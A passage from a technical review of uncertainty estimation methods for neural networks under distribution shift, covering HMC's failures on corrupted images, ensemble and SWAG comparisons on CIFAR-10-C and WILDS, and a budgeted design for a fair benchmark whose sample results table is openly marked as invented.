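In one of the most striking results, on images pixelated at the highest severity, HMC classified 44% correctly while an ordinary network classified 69% correctly, although HMC was more than five points ahead on clean images. In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) attribute such failures to weights that the training data do not constrain.

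The simplest case comes from MNIST, where some pixels near the border are black in every training image. The first layer multiplies these pixels, which have the value 0, by weights that therefore never affect a prediction. If $w_j$ is such a weight and the prior treats it as independent of the others, the likelihood does not depend on it, and Bayes' theorem gives

$$p(w_j \mid \mathcal{D}) = p(w_j).$$

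Each posterior sample therefore contains a random draw from the prior at this position. Suppose a hidden unit has 100 of these weights, each with a prior standard deviation of 0.1, and corruption raises the black pixels to 0.5. The unit's input then changes by a random amount with a standard deviation of $0.1 \times 0.5 \times \sqrt{100} = 0.5$. Averaging over many samples does not remove this error, because the distorted signal in each sample is different and passes through the nonlinear layers. Ordinary training usually penalizes large weights, which pulls unused weights towards zero, so the same corruption hardly affects the network's output.

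The argument also applies to any weighted sum of pixel values that stays constant across the training images. For a convolutional network, the relevant inputs are the small patches processed by the first filters. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, so the differences between them vary little. Noise makes these differences much larger, whereas shifting or rotating an image leaves most patches looking normal. This is consistent with HMC being especially vulnerable to noise on CIFAR-10 and most competitive on rotated, shifted, scaled and sheared digits on MNIST. A test collection with more geometric distortions and less noise would have ranked HMC higher.

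Izmailov and colleagues tested the explanation on MNIST by adding noise in selected directions. HMC and ordinary training were about equally robust to noise along the 50 directions in which the training images varied most. Along the 50 in which they varied least, ordinary training was very robust and HMC was not. Deep ensembles avoid the problem because they average ordinarily trained networks. SWAG and MC dropout also stay close to ordinary training.

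As a remedy, they proposed the *EmpCov prior* for the first layer's weights:

$$p(w^{(1)}) = \mathcal{N}(0,\ \alpha\Sigma + \epsilon I)$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, or of the patches in a convolutional network. In a direction where the inputs have variance $\sigma_i^2$, the weights have a prior variance of $\alpha\sigma_i^2 + \epsilon$. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.0001$, the prior variance would be about 1 where the inputs have a variance of 1, and 0.0001 where they never vary. The prior therefore keeps weights close to zero in directions where the training data don't constrain them.

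On a small convolutional network for CIFAR-10, the new prior made HMC competitive with a deep ensemble of ten networks and was particularly helpful against noise. But HMC was still less accurate than an ordinary network on images with altered contrast, and the new prior alone brought little improvement for a convolutional network on MNIST.

### The prior, the missing augmentation or the inference?

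Imperfect sampling is unlikely to be the main cause of HMC's weakness. The argument about black pixels applies to the exact posterior, so a longer run would still draw the unused weights from the prior.

The lack of augmentation cannot explain why HMC lost more accuracy than the other methods, because none of them used it. It may still matter indirectly, since training on noisy copies, for instance, would constrain some of the weights that clean images leave free. Augmentation is also hard to combine with HMC, because randomly changing the training images also randomizes the posterior density that HMC needs.

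The prior is the best-supported explanation for the weakness. Changing it in the first layer alone removed much of the problem, although a Laplace prior, which allows more large weights than a Gaussian, did not help. Researchers also tried a *cold posterior*, which sharpens the whole posterior by raising its density to a power above 1. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues reported that this made HMC significantly more robust to noise. In later tests by Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, it again helped against noise but improved results over all corruptions only marginally.

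The explanation is less certain for photographs than for MNIST. The proofs require weighted sums that are exactly constant, and the direct measurements of the weights come from MNIST. The tests of the new prior used small networks and one chain of 100 iterations.

Another remedy, ShiftMatch, adjusts the signals from test images so that their spatial correlations match those from training, without changing the prior or the posterior samples. *Robustness to Corruption in Pre-Trained Bayesian Neural Networks* applied it to existing HMC samples, and it improved results on CIFAR-10-C more than the EmpCov prior did. The same samples can therefore score well or badly depending on how the network processes a corrupted image. However, ShiftMatch uses a batch of corrupted test images, so comparing it with methods that process each image separately would be unfair.

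### Closeness to the reference and quality of predictions

Seligmann and colleagues compared more methods with the published HMC samples. Besides agreement, they measured *total variation*, half the sum of the absolute differences between two predictive distributions:

$$\text{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k |p_k - q_k|$$

If HMC gives frog, bird and cat probabilities of 0.60, 0.32 and 0.08, and another method gives 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04, both predict "frog", but the total variation distance between their probabilities is 0.30. The table shows results on CIFAR-10-C. "IVON ensemble" means several networks trained independently with IVON.

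| Method | Accuracy, severity 1 | NLL, severity 1 | Agreement, severity 1 | TV, severity 1 | Accuracy, severity 5 | NLL, severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 83.4% | 0.508 | – | – | 59.2% | 1.225 |
| Single network | 87.2% | 0.518 | 84.8% | 0.238 | 68.9% | 1.494 |
| Deep ensemble | 90.3% | 0.305 | 87.0% | 0.196 | 73.3% | 0.937 |
| MC dropout | 87.2% | 0.400 | 86.5% | 0.184 | 62.9% | 1.312 |
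| Mean-field VI | 83.9% | 0.682 | 84.4% | 0.222 | 58.4% | 2.413 |
| SWAG | 87.6% | 0.388 | 85.6% | 0.179 | 69.6% | 0.927 |
| MultiSWAG | 90.0% | 0.383 | 87.8% | 0.147 | 72.8% | 0.841 |
| IVON ensemble | 84.5% | 0.504 | 86.3% | 0.145 | 65.7% | 0.998 |
| SNGP | 86.7% | 0.560 | 84.4% | 0.231 | 65.7% | 1.256 |

The IVON ensemble came closest to HMC in total variation at severity 1, but its NLL was 0.199 worse than the deep ensemble's. The choice of method therefore depends on whether the goal is to approximate the posterior or to predict well. Closeness to HMC is also an imperfect measure of inference quality. HMC was underconfident on clean and mildly corrupted images, so a method could come closer to it there just by lowering its own confidence.

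At severity 5, HMC's accuracy was 9.7 points lower than the single network's, but its NLL was better (1.225 against 1.494) because it was less overconfident. HMC's average confidence exceeded its accuracy by only 0.054, compared with 0.217 for the single network. HMC is therefore weak on corrupted images when judged by accuracy, but not by every score.

Unequal preparation probably explains part of the accuracy gap. The HMC samples came from training on 40,960 images without augmentation. On clean images, the single network of Seligmann and colleagues reached 92.5% accuracy, while a network of nearly the same design in the HMC study reached only 83.4%. This large difference suggests that Seligmann and colleagues trained their networks with a richer procedure. When Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues prepared all methods alike, HMC and the single network were about equally accurate on corrupted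 images.

The deep ensemble was the most accurate method at both severities, but at severity 5 MultiSWAG had a better NLL, and a single network with SWAG matched the deep ensemble (0.927 ± 0.025 against 0.937 ± 0.036). SWAG needed only one training run, though it averaged 50 draws for each image.

### Natural shifts in photographs

A method that handles artificial noise well may still fail when a camera moves to a new forest. *Prediction Accuracy & Reliability* (Diet, Kassem Sbeyti and Karg, 2024) cites earlier research that found little or no correlation between robustness to synthetic shifts and robustness to natural ones. That research was about classifiers in general, so it doesn't directly show how uncertainty methods would rank.

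Seligmann and colleagues tested this ranking on WILDS, a collection of datasets in which the shift comes from real differences in place, time or equipment. Three of their tasks involved classifying images:

- In iWildCam, the network identifies 182 animal species in photographs from camera traps. The test photographs come from new locations.
- In FMoW, it sorts satellite images into 62 kinds of building and land use. The test images come from different years, and the main score is for the region of the world where the model does worst.
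- In RxRx1, it identifies which of 1,139 genetic treatments a sample of cells received. The test images come from new laboratory batches.

They started from networks pretrained on ImageNet and continued training them on each task, a procedure called *fine-tuning*. The results on the shifted images were:

| Method | iWildCam accuracy | iWildCam NLL | FMoW accuracy | FMoW NLL | RxRx1 accuracy | RxRx1 NLL |
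|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 70.8% | 1.51 | 31.0% | 5.44 | 8.3% | 7.20 |
| Deep ensemble | 75.2% | 1.07 | 34.2% | 3.45 | 12.2% | 5.68 |
| MC dropout | 71.0% | 1.46 | 30.7% | 5.40 | 8.3% | 7.50 |
| SWAG | 73.3% | 1.32 | 30.8% | 4.91 | 8.6% | 7.55 |
| MultiSWAG | 76.2% | 1.01 | 33.8% | 3.24 | 12.6% | 5.82 |
| Last-layer VI | 71.8% | 1.54 | 30.6% | 6.67 | 3.8% | 6.84 |
| SNGP | 70.7% | 1.46 | 23.4% | 3.42 | 6.7% | 7.07 |

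The ensembles' advantage carried over to all three tasks. On FMoW and RxRx1, the single network's NLL was worse than that of a prediction giving every class the same probability (4.13 and 7.04, respectively), while the deep ensemble's was clearly better. MultiSWAG did slightly better still on two of the tasks.

Other parts of the corruption ranking did not carry over. In 2019, MC dropout came closest to ensembles on corrupted CIFAR-10 by Brier score and NLL, but here it barely differed from a single network. On FMoW, SNGP had about the same NLL as the deep ensemble despite an accuracy almost 11 points lower.

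The confidence intervals for the ensembles are probably too narrow. Seligmann and colleagues trained six networks and formed each ensemble of five by leaving one out, so any two ensembles shared four members. The improvements in NLL over a single network are still too large for this overlap to explain.

On RxRx1, the ensemble also raised accuracy on familiar batches by nearly half, from 10.5% to 15.6%. The relative improvement on new batches was almost the same. This fits the view that ensembles do well under shift mainly because they are better classifiers in general.

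### Ensembles of fine-tuned language models

Two of the WILDS tasks involve text. In CivilComments, a model decides whether an online comment is toxic, and the main score is its accuracy on the demographic group where it does worst. In Amazon, it predicts the number of stars from a product review, and the test reviews come from new reviewers. For both tasks, Seligmann and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model:

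| Method | CivilComments accuracy, worst group | CivilComments NLL, worst group | Amazon accuracy | Amazon NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 42.0% | 1.455 | 65.5% | 0.815 |
| Deep ensemble | 41.9% | 1.416 | 65.9% | 0.800 |
| MC dropout | 32.6% | 1.391 | 65.7% | 0.789 |
| SWAG | 44.8% | 0.872 | 63.9% | 0.840 |
| Last-layer VI | 53.7% | 2.192 | 69.5% | 0.898 |
| Ensemble of last-layer VI | 52.5% | 1.801 | 70.9% | 0.748 |

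An ordinary deep ensemble brought almost no benefit. Seligmann and colleagues suspect that the members stayed in the same basin because they all started from the same pretrained weights.

A shared starting point cannot be the whole explanation, because the image ensembles also started from one pretrained network, with only a new output layer initialised at random, and they improved considerably. Training length doesn't explain the difference either, since the iWildCam networks received 97,000 weight updates and the CivilComments networks 84,000. Seligmann and colleagues therefore think the task and the network architecture are responsible, and they caution that the failure may be specific to DistilBERT.

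The paper's conclusion that ensembles yield no benefit for large transformers is broader than its results support. On Amazon, combining several variational networks lowered the NLL from 0.898 to 0.748, the best result in the table. How well variational inference does also depends on the metric. On CivilComments, it raised accuracy by 11.7 points, but its NLL was the worst in the table. All six methods had a worse NLL on that dataset than the 0.693 from always predicting 50%.

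### Street scenes in fog, rain and darkness

*On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (Postels, Segu and colleagues, 2022) tests uncertainty methods on street scenes, where the network assigns a class such as "road" or "pedestrian" to every pixel. It focuses mainly on methods that need only one pass through the network, and compares SNGP and two others with a deep ensemble, MC dropout and the entropy of an ordinary softmax output.

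The two scores, AUROC and rAULC, measure how well the uncertainty separates correct from incorrect pixels, not whether a confidence of 0.8 means 80% accuracy. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen incorrect pixel has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct one. rAULC ranks the pixels by uncertainty and measures how much more accurate the most certain ones are. A random ranking scores 0 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

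The first test, Cityscapes-C, applies the same corruptions as CIFAR-10-C to photographs of German and other city streets. The second, CARLA-C, consists of images from a driving simulator. The networks trained on scenes at midday, and the test gradually lowered the sun below the horizon or increased the rain. All results are averages over five runs:

| Method | Cityscapes-C AUROC | Cityscapes-C rAULC | CARLA-C AUROC | CARLA-C rAULC |
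|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.815 | 0.737 | 0.854 | 0.818 |
| MC dropout | 0.846 | 0.785 | 0.843 | 0.730 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.835 | 0.751 | 0.863 | 0.812 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.759 | 0.853 | 0.813 |
| DDU | 0.731 | 0.542 | 0.467 | −0.038 |
| MIR | 0.729 | 0.564 | 0.744 | 0.619 |

DDU and MIR are single-pass methods that judge uncertainty by how unusual the network's representation is. On Cityscapes-C, dropout had the best scores. SNGP was the only single-pass method that beat softmax entropy, and it scored close to the ensemble. Postels and colleagues had found the same on CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C.

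They write that SNGP also consistently beat softmax entropy on CARLA-C, but its scores there are slightly lower. Dropout fell from first place to clearly below softmax entropy, and the ensemble led on only one of the two scores. DDU did no better than chance. The methods' ranking on filtered photographs was therefore a poor predictor of their ranking under changes in weather and light, although the two tests also used different training images.

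Diet and colleagues studied cutouts of vehicles, pedestrians and signs from real traffic images in bad weather. The best place for the dropout layers depended on the shift. In heavy rain, dropout helped most in the layers that detect simple features, while for fog and unusual objects it worked better in the last layers. ConvNeXt-Tiny was more robust than ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-B0 with every uncertainty method and under every shift they tried.

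How a user turns several predictions into one uncertainty value can also matter. In *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) summarised the same predictions from each model in two ways. One treated the predictions as equally likely, and the other recorded only the highest and lowest probability for each class. Over 14 benchmarks, neither summary was better with every formula for calculating uncertainty. A user who wants to reject doubtful images therefore has to test the formula together with the method.

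### Pretrained vision transformers

Many image classifiers now start from a large pretrained vision transformer, and the older results only partly apply to them. The WILDS experiments are encouraging for ensembles of pretrained convolutional networks but discouraging for ensembles of one pretrained language transformer. A vision transformer takes images as input, as the convolutional networks do, but shares much of its architecture with the language transformer.

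The vision transformer ensemble of Lafage and colleagues does not resolve this, because each member was pretrained separately and the test images were clean. Most users download one set of pretrained weights and could repeat only the fine-tuning. Their ensemble members' predictions might differ much less, which would reduce the benefit of averaging.

The networks' confidence may also change the ranking, because averaging can worsen the calibration of pretrained networks that are already underconfident. On corrupted CIFAR-10 at severity 5, single networks with SWAG were well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.018. MultiSWAG, which combines several of these networks, was underconfident and had an ECE of 0.082. Its accuracy and NLL were still better, so a user who ranked the two methods by ECE alone would choose the one with worse predictions.

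## A worked design for a fair comparison

A small laboratory can meet the conditions on scores, preparation, computation and runs with about 240 hours of GPU time. This example compares seven methods on CIFAR-10-C, then repeats the comparison on a reduced ImageNet-C.

The second stage matters because rankings often change between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) tested 19 methods on 13 uncertainty tasks. On nine of the tasks, the rankings on the two datasets had a correlation of 0.5 or less. Mild corruption also harmed the methods' calibration much less on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. The study took 1.5 GPU-years, so a small laboratory needs a narrower question.

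### The question

"Which method is best under corruption?" has different answers for different budgets. As before, $T$ is the cost of training one plain network, $F$ the cost of one pass through it, and $P$ its number of weights. The table shows how the design changes with the budget:

| Method | At most $4F$ per prediction | At most $4T$ for training |
|---|---|---|
| Wider network | Double width, one pass | The same |
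| MC dropout | One network, four passes | A larger or longer-trained network, any number of passes |
| Mean-field VI | One network, four draws | As for dropout |
| Deep ensemble | Four members | Four members |
| SNGP ensemble | Four members | Two members, at about $1.65T$ each |

This example fixes the prediction compute at $4F$. A single plain network and a single SNGP use only $1F$, so they serve as baselines for measuring the effect of the extra passes.

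The main comparison is between the deep ensemble and the wider network. Both need about $4T$, $4F$ and $4P$, so the result is useful under either budget. The comparison also tests whether the ensemble's advantage comes only from its size.

### Decisions to make before the test

The laboratory publishes a dated document with these rules before it runs any network on the test images:

| Decision | Rule for CIFAR-10 |
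|---|---|
| Network | ResNet-18, with 100 passes through the training data |
| Augmentation | Random mirroring and cropping for every method |
| Data | 45,000 photographs for training and 5,000 for validation, with a new random division in each run |
| Tuning | 20 trials for each type of network |
| Recalibration | One number per method and run, fitted on the clean validation photographs |
| Test | All 10,000 test photographs, with the 15 main corruption types at five severities |
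| Main score | Brier score after recalibration, summed over classes and averaged equally over the 75 corrupted test sets |
| Main comparison | Deep ensemble against wider network, paired by run, with a 95% confidence interval |
| Smallest difference that matters | 0.01 in Brier score |

All methods use the same split of the photographs within a run. Each run uses a new split, so the results include the variation due to the training sample.

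#### Training and tuning

This design starts from the public code of Zamyatin and colleagues, who trained a ResNet-18 in batches of 128 images. Their learning rate started at 0.05 and fell tenfold after one third of the training and again after two thirds. They describe dropout as active only at test time, but here it is also active during training, as the method requires.

Every method gets 100 passes through the data instead of their 75, because SNGP may need longer training.

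The search covers the learning rate and weight decay for every type of network. It also covers the dropout rate for MC dropout, the prior and initial curvature for VI, and the spectral norm bound for SNGP. The learning rates should range from about 0.01 to 0.2 for all methods except VI, which needs its own range because its algorithm, IVON, scales steps differently. The software library *probly* (2026) uses 1,024 random features, a spectral norm bound of 6 and one power iteration per update for SNGP.

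The laboratory chooses the settings with the lowest Brier score on clean validation photographs after recalibration. Twenty random trials have a 64% chance of including at least one of the best 5% of settings. The ensembles reuse the settings of their single networks instead of being tuned separately. This puts them at a slight disadvantage, so a win by an ensemble is more convincing.

#### Recalibration

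Each method gets one fitted parameter to correct its confidence, chosen for the lowest NLL on the 5,000 clean validation photographs. This parameter is the kernel amplitude for SNGP and its ensemble, and a temperature for all other methods. Methods that average several predictions fit the parameter to the averaged probabilities.

The laboratory also publishes the uncorrected scores. As a control, it publishes scores for SNGP with the same variance for every image, which requires no new training.

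#### A pilot

Before choosing the number of runs, the laboratory trains three plain and three wider networks as a pilot and tests them on validation photographs damaged with the four extra corruption types. The spread of the scores gives a rough estimate of the smallest difference that five runs can detect. The pilot also provides timings for the laboratory's hardware.

### Trainings and GPU-hours on CIFAR-10

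Training each of the seven methods separately in all five runs would require 65 networks. The laboratory can train ten fewer by using the ensemble members as the single plain and SNGP networks. The score for "plain network" is then the average score of the four members in each run.

Zamyatin and colleagues report that 75 passes through the data on one RTX A5000, a workstation GPU, took 15 minutes for a single network and 18 for a dropout network. Scaled to 100 passes, these times become 20 and 24 minutes. A double-width network needs about four times as many operations as a plain one, so it would take an estimated 80 minutes.

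IVON should add little training time. In *Variational Visual Question Answering for Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction* (2025), training with IVON took 0.8 to 4.2% longer than with a standard algorithm. The SNGP estimate is less certain. In *Depthwise Separable Convolutions Allow for Fast and Memory-Efficient Spectral Normalization* (2021), spectral normalisation made each pass through CIFAR-10 take 1.63 times as long, but the network was of a different type from the ResNet-18.

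| Network | Minutes per training | Tuning: 20 trainings | Final trainings | Final hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 20 | 6.7 hours | 20 | 6.7 |
| Double width | 80 | 26.7 hours | 5 | 6.7 |
| MC dropout | 24 | 8.0 hours | 5 | 2.0 |
| Mean-field VI | 21 | 7.0 hours | 5 | 1.8 |
| SNGP | 33 | 11.0 hours | 20 | 11.0 |
| Total | – | 59 hours | 55 | 28 |

The whole stage takes about 87 GPU-hours, or less than four days on one GPU. Tuning accounts for two thirds of this. A 25% margin would be sensible, because Zamyatin and colleagues' four-member ensemble took 75 minutes rather than 60 (four times 15).

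VI is the largest risk to this budget. *SVRG and Beyond via Posterior Correction* (2025) trained networks on CIFAR-10 with IVON and other algorithms in batches of 50, and each run of 100 passes took one to two hours. If VI works well only with such small batches, its 25 training runs could take 25 to 50 hours instead of 9.

Testing adds little computation. Each of the five types of network or ensemble uses $4F$ per image, so five runs of each type use $100F$ per image. For the 750,000 corrupted images, that is 75 million forward passes, about as much computation as five or six plain trainings.

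### The ImageNet stage

Published training times for ImageNet differ about tenfold, even for the same network. Leclerc, Ilyas and colleagues (2023) trained a ResNet-50 for 88 passes in 10 GPU-hours on A100 processors, using *FFCV*, a system for loading images quickly. NVIDIA reports about 14 hours for 90 passes on one A100. Shen and colleagues needed 240 GPU-hours for 200 passes, also on A100s, which is equivalent to 108 GPU-hours for 90 passes. Slower data loading and different numerical precision could explain much of the gap.

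For a small laboratory, a ResNet-18 with fast data loading is more realistic. Leclerc and colleagues trained one to 70.6% accuracy in 40 passes, which took 85.5 minutes on a single A100. The design uses this recipe for the final networks and tunes each type of network with ten trials of 16 passes. Each trial takes 35 minutes for a plain network. Short trials may favour settings that learn quickly at first, and the laboratory should mention this limitation.

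Tuning takes 48 A100-hours and the 55 final training runs take 102, so the stage needs about 150 A100-hours. These figures assume the same compute ratios as before, except that spectral normalisation adds only 2%, as measured on ImageNet with a small network.

Shen and colleagues replaced batch normalisation in their ImageNet network with filter response normalisation. If the laboratory does this for VI, it should also train five plain networks with the same change, which adds about seven hours.

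#### The test images

The validation photographs for this stage must come from the ImageNet training set, for example 25 from each class. Lafage and colleagues instead used 1% of the official validation set (500 photographs) to monitor training. Anyone who does this must remove those photographs from every part of ImageNet-C.

All 19 corruption types at five severities contain 4.75 million images. NVIDIA measured 3,382 images per second for a ResNet-50 on a V100, an older GPU. At that speed, one pass over the collection takes 23 minutes, not counting slow data loading. The numbers grow quickly with repeated passes:

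| Test | Forward passes | Hours at this speed |
|---|---|---|
| One network, one pass | 4.75 million | 0.4 |
| This design, five runs at $20F$ per image | 475 million | 39 |
| Five dropout networks, 128 passes each | 3.04 billion | 250 |
| This design on the reduced collection | 45 million | 3.7 |

The reduced collection has 10,000 photographs, ten from each class. Applying the 15 main corruption types to each at severities 1, 3 and 5 gives 450,000 images. A ResNet-18 needs fewer operations than a ResNet-50, so computation should take less time than the table suggests. The laboratory should load each batch once and run every network on it, because reading and decoding the files could otherwise take longer than the predictions.

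### What to cut if the budget is halved

The two stages together take about 238 GPU-hours of training. Three cuts reduce this to about 121:

| Cut | Hours saved | Cost in conclusions |
|---|---|---|
| On ImageNet, train only the deep ensemble and the wider network | 64 | No ranking of dropout, VI or SNGP on ImageNet-C |
| Halve the tuning trials in both stages | 44 | A poor score is more likely to come from poor settings |
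| Leave out the SNGP ensemble on CIFAR-10 | 8 | No evidence on combining SNGP with ensembling |

Cutting from five runs to three would save about 52 hours in the full design but double the width of the confidence interval for the same spread. Testing on fewer images would save only a few hours.

Dropping ImageNet would save 150 hours. The laboratory could then use 28 of them for five more CIFAR-10 runs and stay within half the original budget. This would give a more precise answer, but only for small photographs and ten classes. It is the better choice for a paper that makes no claim beyond CIFAR-10.

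### The results table to publish

**Every score in this table is invented.** The table shows the layout for the CIFAR-10-C stage, with 95% confidence intervals over five runs. The cost column gives training time, prediction computation and stored weights in units of $T$, $F$ and $P$.

| Method | Cost ($T$ / $F$ / $P$) | Brier, recalibrated (invented) | Brier, uncorrected (invented) | NLL, recalibrated (invented) | Accuracy (invented) | Signed ECE, recalibrated (invented) |
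|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 1 / 1 / 1 | 0.385 ± 0.008 | 0.421 | 0.93 | 74.0% | −0.08 |
| Wider network | 4 / 4 / 4 | 0.366 ± 0.008 | 0.402 | 0.88 | 75.4% | −0.08 |
| MC dropout, 4 passes | 1.2 / 4 / 1 | 0.370 ± 0.007 | 0.389 | 0.87 | 74.3% | −0.06 |
| Mean-field VI, 4 draws | 1.05 / 4 / 2 | 0.374 ± 0.009 | 0.386 | 0.88 | 74.1% | −0.06 |
| SNGP | 1.65 / 1 / 1.1 | 0.376 ± 0.007 | 0.398 | 0.88 | 74.2% | −0.06 |
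| Deep ensemble, 4 members | 4 / 4 / 4 | 0.342 ± 0.006 | 0.355 | 0.80 | 76.3% | −0.05 |
| SNGP ensemble, 4 members | 6.6 / 4 / 4.4 | 0.336 ± 0.006 | 0.347 | 0.78 | 76.6% | −0.04 |

A second table should give the Brier score for each corruption family and severity. The laboratory should also release the scores of every run for all 75 test sets, so that others can use different weights.

The main comparison needs the difference within each run. Suppose the ensemble's Brier score was lower than the wider network's by 0.017, 0.021, 0.024, 0.026 and 0.032. The mean is 0.024 and the standard deviation is 0.0056, which gives a 95% interval of

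$$0.024 \pm 2.78 \times \frac{0.0056}{\sqrt{5}} = 0.024 \pm 0.007.$$

The whole interval lies above the 0.01 that the laboratory chose in advance as the smallest difference that matters. These invented results would justify the following sentence:

On CIFAR-10-C, an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks had a mean Brier score 0.024 lower (95% interval 0.017 to 0.031) than a single double-width network. The two used about the same amount of storage and of compute for training and prediction, and both were recalibrated on clean photographs.

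These results would not justify the claim that "deep ensembles are the best method under corruption". The SNGP ensemble scores better in the table, although it exceeds a training budget of $4T$ and its lead of 0.006 is below the threshold of 0.01. The other comparisons are secondary, and any significance tests on them need a correction for multiple comparisons.

### Software

No single library makes the whole experiment easy. Uncertainty Baselines covers all the methods but is awkward to run on a small laboratory's hardware, while Torch-Uncertainty is easier to use but lacks SNGP.

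#### Uncertainty Baselines

Google's library contains 83 baselines, each a complete experiment with one method on one task. Nado and colleagues list deep ensembles, MC dropout, VI and SNGP for both CIFAR and ImageNet. The CIFAR versions typically use a Wide ResNet 28-10, and the ImageNet versions a ResNet-50.

On clean CIFAR-10 images, the plain Wide ResNet reaches 96.0% accuracy. Wenzel and colleagues report 95.9% for dropout and 94.7% for VI with the same library and network. A laboratory that gets much lower values for these baselines probably has an error in its setup.

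The library's default settings cannot replace equal tuning. Google Research described the baselines as extensively tuned in its 2021 announcement, but by then it had fully released the tuning results and trained models only for the retinopathy task. For CIFAR and ImageNet, users have to check each method's paper.

According to the instructions, reproducing the baselines often requires TPUs, Google's specialised processors. The total batch size often depends on the number of processor cores, so moving an experiment from eight cores to one GPU can change the training itself as well as its speed.

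The library had no stable release in spring 2025. On 29 April 2025, ecosyste.ms, a site that tracks open-source software, listed 122 open issues and a last change made that day, so its record does not show whether maintenance has continued since. A laboratory should check the repository and run one baseline before committing to the library.

#### Torch-Uncertainty

Torch-Uncertainty, a PyTorch library that Lafage and colleagues described in November 2025, runs on ordinary GPUs. It includes deep ensembles, MC dropout, variational networks and temperature scaling. It also computes accuracy, NLL, Brier score and ECE, and counts parameters and operations. Zamyatin and colleagues used its default settings, so their experiment is a convenient template.

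Lafage and colleagues left out SNGP because they consider Gaussian processes hard to scale to large models. TorchUncertainty's ready-made *WideResNetBaseline* offers plain and dropout versions and several compact ensembles, but no variational version. IVON can provide one without special layers.

The laboratory could adapt SNGP code from *probly* or from Lightning-UQ-Box, another PyTorch library. The code by Mucsányi and colleagues also includes SNGP, along with dropout and ensembles, but not mean-field VI. Whichever version it chooses, the laboratory should use the same code to load data and score results for SNGP as for the other methods.

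Torch-Uncertainty can save the best version of a network separately for each validation score, but reporting accuracy from one version and Brier score from another would combine results that no single version achieved. It also distributes its own generated versions of some corrupted datasets, so the laboratory should use the original CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C files or state that it used others.

TorchUncertainty was maintained more recently than Uncertainty Baselines. ecosyste.ms recorded a change on 10 December 2025 and 22 open issues later that month. In May 2026, the current release was 0.10.1, and TorchUncertainty's *Uncertainty quantification in PyTorch* still carried a warning that the library was in early development. The laboratory should therefore record the exact version and keep it unchanged until the last run is complete.
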